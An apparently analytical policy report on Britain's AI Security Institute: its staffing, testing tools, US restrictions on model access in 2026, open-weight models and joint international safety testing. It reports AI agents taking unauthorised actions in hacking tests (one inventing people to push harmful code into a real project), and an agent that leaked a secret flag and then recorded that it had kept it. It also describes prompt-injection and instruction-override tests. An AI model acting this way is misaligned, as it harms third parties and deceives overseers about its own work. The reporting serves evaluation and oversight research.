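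Among the institute's leaders, Irving and Summerfield were still there in 2026. Leung joined in October 2023 and gave up her full-time job at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she is staying on as vice-chair and taking a part-time post at Stanford University. The director has changed more often. *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a former director became DSIT's interim head of AI in August 2025. Beaumont later served as interim director, and by November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

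Three years is a fairly long time to stay in a field where people change jobs often, but senior people with titles and public reputations may stay longer than the engineers who write the tests.

The 15 appointments at senior pay in 2025 raise a bigger concern, because all were for 24 months. If AISI hired everyone on such terms and never renewed them, half its staff would leave every year. If recruits also took two years to become competent, as in the earlier staffing example, AISI would never have any competent staff. It avoids the worst of this by hiring people who are already good at the work, and it will presumably keep some of the 15. The first of their terms should end in 2027, and the number who stay would be the best evidence so far about AISI's turnover.

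AISI may also lose staff to overwork. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several staff had taken leave or seen counsellors because of mental distress. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?") (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, summarises the report. Four people familiar with the matter blamed intense testing before each new release and the strain of watching the technology spread and improve faster than expected. The sources were anonymous, and "several" out of about 200 may be no worse than in other demanding jobs. Still, absences are hard to cover when testing time is as short as it was with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the technical staff.

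Politics can also cause staff losses, as the example of AISI's American counterpart shows. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and Axios reported that month that its parent agency planned to dismiss many recent hires. New recruits on probation are among the easiest government employees to remove. People on two-year contracts are similarly vulnerable, because a government that loses interest can let their contracts run out.

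### Do people who move take the knowledge with them?

Some movement of staff between AISI and the developers is useful. Testing methods change so quickly that somebody who left OpenAI in 2022 knows little about how it tests models now. A recruit who left last month knows, for example, which tools get the most out of a model and which of the company's tests its own staff distrust. An institute that kept the same people for 15 years, as the Italian firms did, would have to learn all this from outside.

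Departures do more harm when the person joins a developer, which then employs someone who understood AISI's tests and may remember the private tasks. The public may still benefit if that person makes the developer's models safer, but the state is less able to check them. A move within government does much less harm. AISI's former director moved to the department that decides AI policy, where his knowledge may be more useful than it was at AISI.

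On balance, staff movement has probably helped AISI so far, because it started with almost nobody and recruited people it could not have trained in three years. That could change as AISI stops growing, because it will then need newcomers to replace the people who leave.

Staff moves to AI developers also raise doubts about AISI's independence, because an evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year may hesitate to embarrass it. AISI also depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer that disliked a finding could stop sharing them. I expect this dependence to matter more, because it affects the whole institute and not only staff looking for another job.

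AISI has still published unwelcome results, including the GPT-6 Astra finding and a February 2026 description of an automated way to break the best-defended models. Like the Huawei centre's annual criticism of Huawei, these results are good evidence that AISI is not a mouthpiece for the developers, though they cannot show what it softened or left out.

The Civil Service Commission's list gives each person's name, job and length of contract. Adding former employers and any shares they still hold would take little effort and let outsiders judge the risk. AISI could also have its independence checked every year, as the Huawei centre did by Ernst & Young.

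### What AISI has written down for others

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. Since then more than 240 people have contributed to it, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software, because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves".

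In June 2026 AISI released an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and software that a testing team needs alongside Inspect. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides the guide into five layers.

| Layer | What it helps a new team to do |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Write and run tests that others can repeat |
| Isolate | Contain a model while it runs code that nobody has checked |
| Connect | Record requests to the developers' models and control what they cost |
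| Run | Give researchers the machines, data and computing they need |
| Scale | Host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer |

AISI says that every serious team had been building such things from scratch, and that other organisations could use the playbook to build "their own AISI". The playbook should save them months. In Collins's terms, much of this knowledge was concealed only because nobody had taken the trouble to publish it.

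The playbook's layers cover infrastructure, so they leave out the steps that depend most on experience: choosing the threat, writing realistic tasks, eliciting capabilities and interpreting the results. The ready-made tests come from public benchmarks, so developers may have trained their models on them. A playbook also cannot provide access to unreleased models.

A state that followed the playbook carefully could reach level 2 and would have the equipment for level 3. Apollo and METR already knew how to evaluate models, so their enthusiasm fits the prediction that free tools help capable teams most. A better test of the playbook would be whether a government team that started with no staff could use it to design a good evaluation of its own.

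### Is Britain too unusual to copy?

An official in a smaller importing state could reasonably object that Britain had advantages few other importing states have. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain also has many other people who know how to test AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government figure of 12,500 jobs in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems. In an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself "the world's largest and best-funded team" of its kind.

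Google DeepMind may matter less for access than it seems. It belongs to an American company, and AISI works with it by agreement, as it does with the other developers. The Mythos and Astra results concern models from two American developers headquartered outside Britain.

Its effect on hiring is probably greater. A researcher in London can spend two years at AISI and then return to a developer without moving, which makes a temporary job with lower pay much easier to accept. A state without a frontier developer would have to either persuade people to move there or let them work from elsewhere. Even AISI opened an office in San Francisco to recruit.

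The £66 million is less of an obstacle. AISI had about 30 technical researchers when it published its first tests, and today roughly half its staff are technical. A body with 30 technical researchers and the same ratio would have 60 people and, at £330,000 each, cost about £20 million a year. This estimate is rough because some costs, such as secure computers, do not shrink with the number of staff. Testing was also easier in 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, so 30 researchers today would have to cover fewer kinds of risk.

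Many governments could copy the hiring exemptions almost for free, and for some this may be the most useful part of the British example. A body that needs six months to make an offer will lose good candidates whatever it pays. The relationship with developers is harder to copy. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that, after the Mythos tests, Britain's technology secretary said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI. Britain can teach them how it tests models, but it cannot make Anthropic give them a model to test.

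A smaller state would do better to copy the AISI of 2024 than the AISI of 2026, and to start with a field it already knows. If it has a good cyber-defence agency, it could hire a few experienced evaluators there to test open-weight models for hacking ability, which doesn't require the developers' permission.

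## The American restrictions of 2026 on foreign access to models

The US government restricted foreign access to models twice in 2026. In June it stopped Anthropic from supplying two of its models to foreigners without a licence. In September the White House asked for new models to be withheld from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Both restrictions were temporary, and by November AISI was again testing new models from both companies.

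### The June directive

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic had published a system card describing the two models' abilities and risks three days earlier. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

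Access then returned in stages, starting with selected trusted partners. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July. An earlier version of Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that this kind of hacking ability reportedly prompted the directive.

A government can cut off a hosted model much faster than physical equipment. Huawei's base stations in Britain kept working after the American sanctions of 2020, whereas Mythos 5 and Fable 5 stopped working for every user.

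### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. American testers, including METR, did get the model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 and its sister model Fable 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released.

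On 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House's request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not receive the models released that week. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official had confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg.

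The White House may not have been the only reason AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, which suggests Washington played a part. But Anthropic also had reason to be careful. In July, AI agents in AISI's hacking tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' hacking safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic responded by pausing some outside hacking evaluations.

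OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that Washington was not the whole explanation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated two days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, includes evaluations by AISI. If the White House was already holding models back from AISI, either it made an exception for GPT-6 Astra or American agencies had finished with the model in time for AISI to evaluate it.

Whatever the reason, AISI lost the chance to check Anthropic's claim, before release, that Mythos 5.1 behaved less harmfully than the earlier model. Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80%. AISI had seen the earlier model misbehave in its own tests, so few outsiders were better placed to judge the claim.

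### Washington's reasons for testing first

A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument is partly reasonable. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software endangers anyone who has not fixed them, and a head start gives American agencies time to do so. AISI also tests models with their safeguards off, and the July incident showed that such tests can go wrong.

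However, AISI could test a model at the same time as the American agencies without slowing them down. AISI and CAISI staff worked together on a Chinese model that same July. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so they need the warning just as early. The point about American companies does not concern safety and would apply equally to every other importing state.

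### After the reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in the Straits Times, gives no reason for the change. The Telegraph's report came seventeen days after Politico's, but the interruption had begun by 1 September for Anthropic's models.

Seventeen days is a short time even in AI. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean growth of about 9% in seventeen days. The greater harm is that models are tested after release instead of before. The two companies launched at least five models in September, so a hold of a few weeks can affect several.

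AISI has since regained access to both companies' models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release on 17 November. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on AISI's testing in the model's system card. That section is in the part on alignment, which suggests that AISI studied how the model behaves but doesn't show that it tested the model's hacking ability.

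The OpenAI test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building, with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test other companies' models.

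AISI needed OpenAI's help as well as Washington's consent, because OpenAI had to switch off the model's hacking safeguards.

### Depending on the exporting state

The September request affected only level 4 of evaluation capacity, because AISI could still test models once the public could use them. The June shut-off also blocked levels 2 and 3 for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because outsiders could not test those models even through the public interface while it lasted. A state that could only read other people's reports lost only the reports that the restrictions prevented people from writing.

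An exporting state could also use access to discourage criticism, though this is only an inference. Britain, at least, does not seem to have stayed quiet to get its access back. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported on the day of the reversal that the British government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI. A smaller state, with less to offer in return, might be more cautious.

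### Depending on the developer's goodwill

Even when no government objects, the developer decides which version of a model an evaluator sees. The biosecurity group SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, about three weeks before release. OpenAI supplied several variants, including one with no biological safeguards and one with only the outer filters switched off. The second had been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but an early version of it rarely refused to help evade the screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time.

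The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), so a ministry testing the public product would have noticed neither the fault nor the repair. SecureBio knew about the change because OpenAI told it. It is fairly safe to infer that a developer could make a similar change to a released model without telling foreign governments, whose earlier test results would then be out of date.

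Developers can also limit a model's help on particular subjects. In the 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had reduced the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at building frontier language models, and noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. In June the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that users would not be told when this was happening.

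This could seriously mislead an evaluator. Suppose an importing state wants to know how much a model could speed up AI research, a development AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister about in November. If its team tests the model through the public interface, the safeguard may produce a low score and lead the team to conclude that the model has little ability. A team that had read the system card would at least know to distrust that result. The terms of service are a second problem, since a state that used Claude to help build its own competing model would break its contract.

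As of November, anyone could use Fable 5.2, while organisations had to apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model and that Fable has stronger safeguards on hacking and biology. A foreign evaluator that wants to measure the model's ability in those areas therefore needs Anthropic to approve its application for Mythos.

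Access agreements could also restrict what an evaluator publishes, but AISI's work shows little sign of this. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reversal, it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the July incident. The study found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also gave poor reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. AISI published the study while it still needed Anthropic's cooperation, though an institute with a weaker reputation might not have taken that risk.

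### Depending on a supplier built into public services

Vendor lock-in means that a buyer depends so heavily on a supplier that it is hard to switch, refuse the supplier's terms or publish unwelcome findings. The June shut-off showed that some governments already used American models enough to notice losing them, but not how much replacing them would cost. The evidence that lock-in weakens AI evaluation is still indirect. The best comparison is with Huawei's British customers, who kept its equipment despite years of bad reports.

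Switching costs can make a good evaluation useless. Suppose a tax office has two years left on its contract for an AI model, and the state's evaluators find a fault that will cost the public £3 million a year, or £6 million if the office stays. If moving to another model costs £10 million, the office will probably stay. If it had built its software so that it could change models for £2 million, the same evaluation would lead it to leave.

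A ministry that depends too heavily on an AI supplier to leave it may also prefer not to hear about faults in the supplier's model. If the ministry pays for the evaluators or appoints their director, it can discourage them from looking for faults. This too is an inference, but it is a good reason to keep evaluators separate from the departments that buy AI.

Evaluators can themselves become locked in to a vendor if their testing software runs on that vendor's model. For example, an evaluator that used Fable 5 to grade open-ended answers would have lost access to it in June. A silent update to the grading model could do more damage because nobody would notice it.

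Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It reports

0.90 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%

The vendor then updates the grader, which now catches 75% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 8.4% of all answers, so the tested model seems safer, although it has not changed. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping an open-weight model as a second grader and regularly testing both graders on the same set of human-marked answers.

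### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

Open-weight models reduce all three dependences, because a state that has downloaded one can keep and test it without anyone's permission. How useful they are depends on how far they trail closed models. The most detailed recent evidence on this gap concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026 and promised to release as downloadable weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

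| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in a simulated company network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers of that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The browser flaws come from ExploitBench, which also gives credit for partial success. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. The zero in the table is strong evidence of a gap, because a model that fails all 41 tasks probably has a true success rate below 9%, by the Wilson formula. The single takeover in ten is weaker evidence, consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 40%. But even one success shows that an open-weight model can break into a weakly defended network from start to finish, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop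 it from trying.

AISI and CAISI had disabled the safeguards on the closed models in the comparison, so a criminal using those models through the public interface would probably get less out of them than the table suggests. The gap between what attackers can get from open and closed models in practice may therefore be narrower.

The simulated network matches the description of The Last Ones, on which Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. If the test conditions were similar, Kimi K3 in July was slightly better than the best model before Mythos Preview and clearly worse than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. That implies a lag of more than three months. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is consistent with this.

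A lag of four to seven months matters because closed models improve quickly. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed model can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the open-weight model can complete two-hour tasks, the closed one can complete tasks of roughly three and a half to five and a half hours. A state that tests only open-weight models can therefore learn a good deal about what closed models could do several months earlier, but it will discover new dangers late.

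### Does practice on open models keep the skill alive?

If it forgot at the rates researchers estimated for wartime shipyards, a team that stopped testing altogether would keep between 13% and 70% of its knowledge after seven months. Practising on open-weight models should prevent much of that loss, because most of the work is the same. The team still has to choose a threat, write tasks, build agent software, find the right token limit and read transcripts for cheating. It can also retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. Some lessons about behaviour probably carry over too, since AISI found problems like those of Mythos 5 in models from several companies.

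Other skills can only be learned on a closed model. A team that tests only open-weight models cannot practise attacking the filters and monitors that developers put around their hosted models, because open-weight models do not come with them. It also gets no experience of negotiating access or of finishing a test in the few days before a release.

Designing hard tests would also be difficult. GPT-6 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network on every attempt. If a team had built that network but could test only models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, every attempt would have failed, and the team could not have known whether the network was secure or the next model would break into it.

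Nobody has measured how well these skills transfer. A fair test would be to have a team that has worked only on open-weight models evaluate a closed model that AISI has already tested, then see how much of the model's ability the team missed.

Running the best open-weight models also takes expensive equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes if each is stored in one byte. That would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the model's computations would need more. A state could rent the chips, but the provider would often be an American company.

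The supply of new open-weight models is uncertain too. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, doubts that Chinese companies will keep giving away their best models once other countries depend on them. Woodward and Rogoyski also consider open-weight models a more politically exposed fallback than people usually assume. Neither problem affects models that a state has already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind the frontier.

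### Import deals and guaranteed access

Leicht argues that middle powers (states with some influence but no frontier developer) need the best models to compete economically, run their governments and defend themselves. They have little chance of building such models, because the United States and China are too far ahead in money, chips, energy and talent. Leicht also considers ordinary subscriptions too unreliable, because young companies keep changing their prices and products. Leicht therefore recommends that governments sign long-term agreements with developers that cover government use and set conditions for private buyers.

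These agreements would have to deal with several kinds of disruption. A supplier might raise its prices, offer a weaker model, or run short of computing power and serve other customers first. Or the exporting state might cut off access altogether, which Leicht regards as a "nuclear option" because it would destroy the exporter's credibility. The June directive was a brief version of such a cutoff, and the United States imposed it even though doing so probably lost the country some trust.

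One objection to Leicht's proposal is that a contract with Anthropic cannot override an order from the Commerce Department. A promise from the US government would be worth more, but a later administration could break it. Leicht notes that the closest existing arrangement, a technology deal between Britain and the United States, has stalled, and acknowledges concern that Washington will use such deals to win concessions on other matters. Leicht also helped write a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, and says openly that the proposal is partly an argument for selling American AI.

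For evaluation, the larger weakness of Leicht's agreements is that they mainly guarantee supply. A state could secure a reliable supply of a model that its evaluators are not allowed to test properly. It should therefore ask, in the same agreement, for the right to test a version with the safeguards off, to be notified of changes, and to publish its findings. It could also ask to keep the last tested version for a few months after any suspension, although an export order might override that too.

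Skill at evaluation may help a state win such terms, because a developer has more reason to argue for a foreign tester's access if the tester's work is useful to it. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" under its own rules, and AISI's results supported that rating.

### More suppliers and domestic hosting

Buying from several suppliers makes switching easier and gives the state more bargaining power. Leicht recommends building software that can run on different companies' models, which would have helped the tax office in the earlier example. But the September request covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a second American supplier would not have helped AISI much.

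Suppose that each year any given developer has a 10% chance of withdrawing its model, and the US government has a 5% chance of blocking access to all American models. A state with one American supplier then has a 14.5% chance of losing access in a given year. A second American supplier lowers this to about 6%, but a third lowers it only to about 5.1%, because the government could still block all three. A Chinese supplier would reduce that risk but bring others, and Leicht thinks most middle powers should stay with the United States. Each extra supplier also gives the state's evaluators another model to test.

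Hosting models within its borders gives a state more control over its data and over when a model changes. Woodward and Rogoyski think hosting is realistic for many states, but training frontier models at the leaders' pace is not. Evaluators would benefit most if the developer agreed to leave a tested version unchanged, because their results would then stay valid for the version that public services use.

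A closed model hosted on domestic computers may still need an American licence, and developers may refuse to store their most valuable weights abroad. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so hosting models for the whole economy would be expensive for most states. Leicht suggests reserving secure domestic computers for national security. That seems sensible, and evaluators should also have some of these machines to test open-weight models.

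### Testing as a condition of purchase

A government can refuse to buy a model until its own evaluators have tested it. As with Huawei, the best time to set conditions is before signing. For AI, those conditions could include access to a version without safeguards, notice before each significant update, and the right to stop paying if faults aren't fixed. This needs no new law, and it would give the evaluators' findings some force.

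But a small government may not be a valuable enough customer to get these terms, and if it insists, its public services may have to use a weaker model. The condition covers only what the government buys, so citizens and companies can still use untested models over the internet. The European Union's law reaches further because it covers models sold to anyone in its market. A purchase contract also cannot help if Washington forbids the test.

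States that bought together would be harder to refuse. If ten of them accepted the same test, a developer could win ten contracts by cooperating once. Joint reviews of medicines in southern Africa work similarly. But the states would first need an evaluation they all trusted.

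## Joint testing by Singapore, Japan, Kenya and other states

Many states would probably trust an evaluation only if many of them helped build it, and some have been practising this since 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called NAAIMES, began that November with ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union.

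In a pilot test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran one model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made Britain the coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later CAISI said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The United States took no part in the two large joint tests of 2025, so states that import most of their AI did much of the work on those tests.

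### Six thousand prompts in ten languages

The first of these tests, in early 2025, compared how reliably models refuse harmful requests in English and in other languages. According to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the nine participants divided the work. They took 699 English prompts from existing collections, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. They then used software and native speakers to translate these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, producing over 6,000 translated prompts.

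Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third model grade the answers. Each institute also graded the answers in one to three languages by hand. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts on their own set-ups to see whether the results changed.

One model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time on average and the other 74%. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English, and on privacy the English answers were worse than those in other languages. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time. South Korea's reviewers found 98 cases in which such an attack succeeded in Korean but not in English and 29 in which it succeeded in English but not in Korean,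 a difference too large to be chance.

The automated grader's verdict differed from the human marker's on 19% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 11% of the Mandarin ones. The rate was between 5% and 10% for Farsi, French and Korean, and lower for the other four languages. The grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a professional. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker thought it helped the user carry out the test.

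Human marks are not a perfect standard either. South Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and some changed their minds when they read the same answer again. A disagreement rate of 7% for Korean therefore doesn't mean the grader was wrong 7% of the time.

Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not say which one produced which results, so a ministry could not have used the findings to choose between them. The members were mainly trying to improve their methods, and leaving the results unattributed may have made it easier for them to work together, since Mistral is a French company and France took part. But an importing state will eventually need evaluators who say which product failed.

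### What the local testers noticed

Kenya's reviewers found that the grader had recorded a Swahili answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal. Refusals were less direct in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt no can seem rude, so a grader looking for direct refusals may miss polite ones.

Canada's reviewers checked the Cantonese and had to rewrite much of the machine translation because the software kept slipping into Mandarin. They also noticed that a prompt meant to make the models breach copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. In Britain, where the poem is still in copyright, an answer that reproduced it could have been a failure.

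Many people in London and Washington speak these languages, so a British or American institute could hire some of them. Canada similarly supplied the expertise in Telugu, an Indian language, for a network that India has not joined. Expertise in local law and crime is harder to hire, because an outsider may not realize there is anything to ask about. For example, a standard bias test used in the United States covers race, religion and disability but not caste, so evaluators in India had to adapt it or build their own.

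In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, cites the joint test as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English. This shows that developers have noticed the language results, but not that any company has fixed the weakness.

### Testing agents for fraud and leaks

The same nine participants then tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

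In some of the fraud and leak tasks, the user made an openly malicious request, such as asking the agent to find a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send money to a stranger. In a third kind, the user's request could cause a leak by accident, as when a user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file and one of them contained a password.

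Each language had 156 tasks, most adapted from public collections. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the agent would need. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools into eight languages, which was harder than translating questions. For example, an agent could fail just because a translator had changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool. Singapore again ran the tests, and the other institutes marked the results. France also tried a different grading prompt on another model, and South Korea tested models of different sizes.

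The larger, closed model passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons.

The differences between languages are also uncertain. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the testers ran each task only once per model and language. Comparing results on the same task in two languages is more informative, and South Korea's reviewers did this for 239 pairs of results. The agents passed both versions in 62 pairs, only the English version in 50, only the Korean version in nine and neither in 118. They were more likely to go straight ahead with the task in Korean, and to stop and ask a question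 in English.

Automated grading was much less reliable here than in the language test. One grader disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, except in Mandarin, where they were too strict. A separate analysis of the Swahili results in the same report gives slightly higher rates of 38% and 42%. People passed only about 35% of the Swahili results, so on those figures a grader that failed all of them would have agreed with people slightly more often than either model did.

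For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the European Union ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, and the models made most of their gains before 1 million. AISI later found that newer models gain a great deal from far more tokens. Both findings can be right because the models differ, but a state that relied on the first and then stopped testing would now be seriously underestimating what models can do.

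### Two institutes run the same test

In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea published a smaller study that gives more evidence of how far one state can trust another's results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 everyday office tasks, such as handling a refund or writing a public help page. Each country's institute wrote six. The study tested whether an agent would leak private information while doing these tasks, with no attacker involved.

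The institutes agreed on the tasks, the three models to test, the marking criteria and the model that would grade the results. Each then built its own set-up, Singapore with in-house software and South Korea with Inspect. They ran every task ten times with each model, for a total of 720 runs. The table shows how often an agent met every criterion for both completing the task and protecting the data.

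| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's set-up | South Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore | B | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore | C | 23% | 27% |
| South Korea | A | 21% | 20% |
| South Korea | B | 36% | 32% |
| South Korea | C | 19% | 18% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce on independently built set-ups. The table is more encouraging, since five of the six pairs of results are within five points of each other and Model B comes first every time. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where it was almost perfectly safe in both set-ups but completed fewer tasks correctly in South Korea's. Either institute's results would have led a ministry to the same choice of the most careful model, but could have badly misled it about how often Model B would finish the work.

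The transcripts showed problems that the scores did not reflect. In one run, a customer asking for a refund had an internal risk flag that the agent was not supposed to reveal. The agent noted this rule in its reasoning, told the customer about the flag anyway, and then recorded that it had kept the flag secret. An evaluator who read only the agent's account of its work would have passed the agent.

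### How far each state has got

Comparable figures for staff and budgets are scarce. The list of contributors to the 2025 agent test gives a rough idea of how many people each state could spare. The list seems to follow the order of countries, and the numbers below depend on that. They do not show how many people each institute employs.

| State | Contributors to the agent test | Best evidence of skill | Level of evaluation capacity |
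|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 12 | Ran tests in ten languages, wrote agent tasks, built its own software | 3 |
| South Korea | 7 | Wrote six agent tasks and built a set-up to run all 12 | 3 |
| Australia | 14 | Ran the Mandarin prompts and some of the hacking tests itself | 2, possibly higher |
| Japan | 3 | Ran the Japanese prompts itself | 2, possibly 3 |
| Kenya | 4 | Wrote ten fraud tasks, which Singapore ran | Part of 3 |
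| India | None | Not a member of the network | Unclear |

Japan may belong at level 3 because its National Institute of Informatics wrote one of the collections used in the language test. But that is a research institute, and a country's AI safety institute may not have the same skills. Australia also borrowed expertise, including from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya shows that a state can design part of a test before it can run one. The evaluators who adapted the bias test for India did level 3 work, but that is not evidence that the Indian government can do the same.

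None of the joint tests puts a state at level 4, though Singapore is trying to get there. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft in June 2026, after Mythos Preview had alarmed governments, to explore ways of getting access to frontier models for testing. The memorandum does not itself provide that access.

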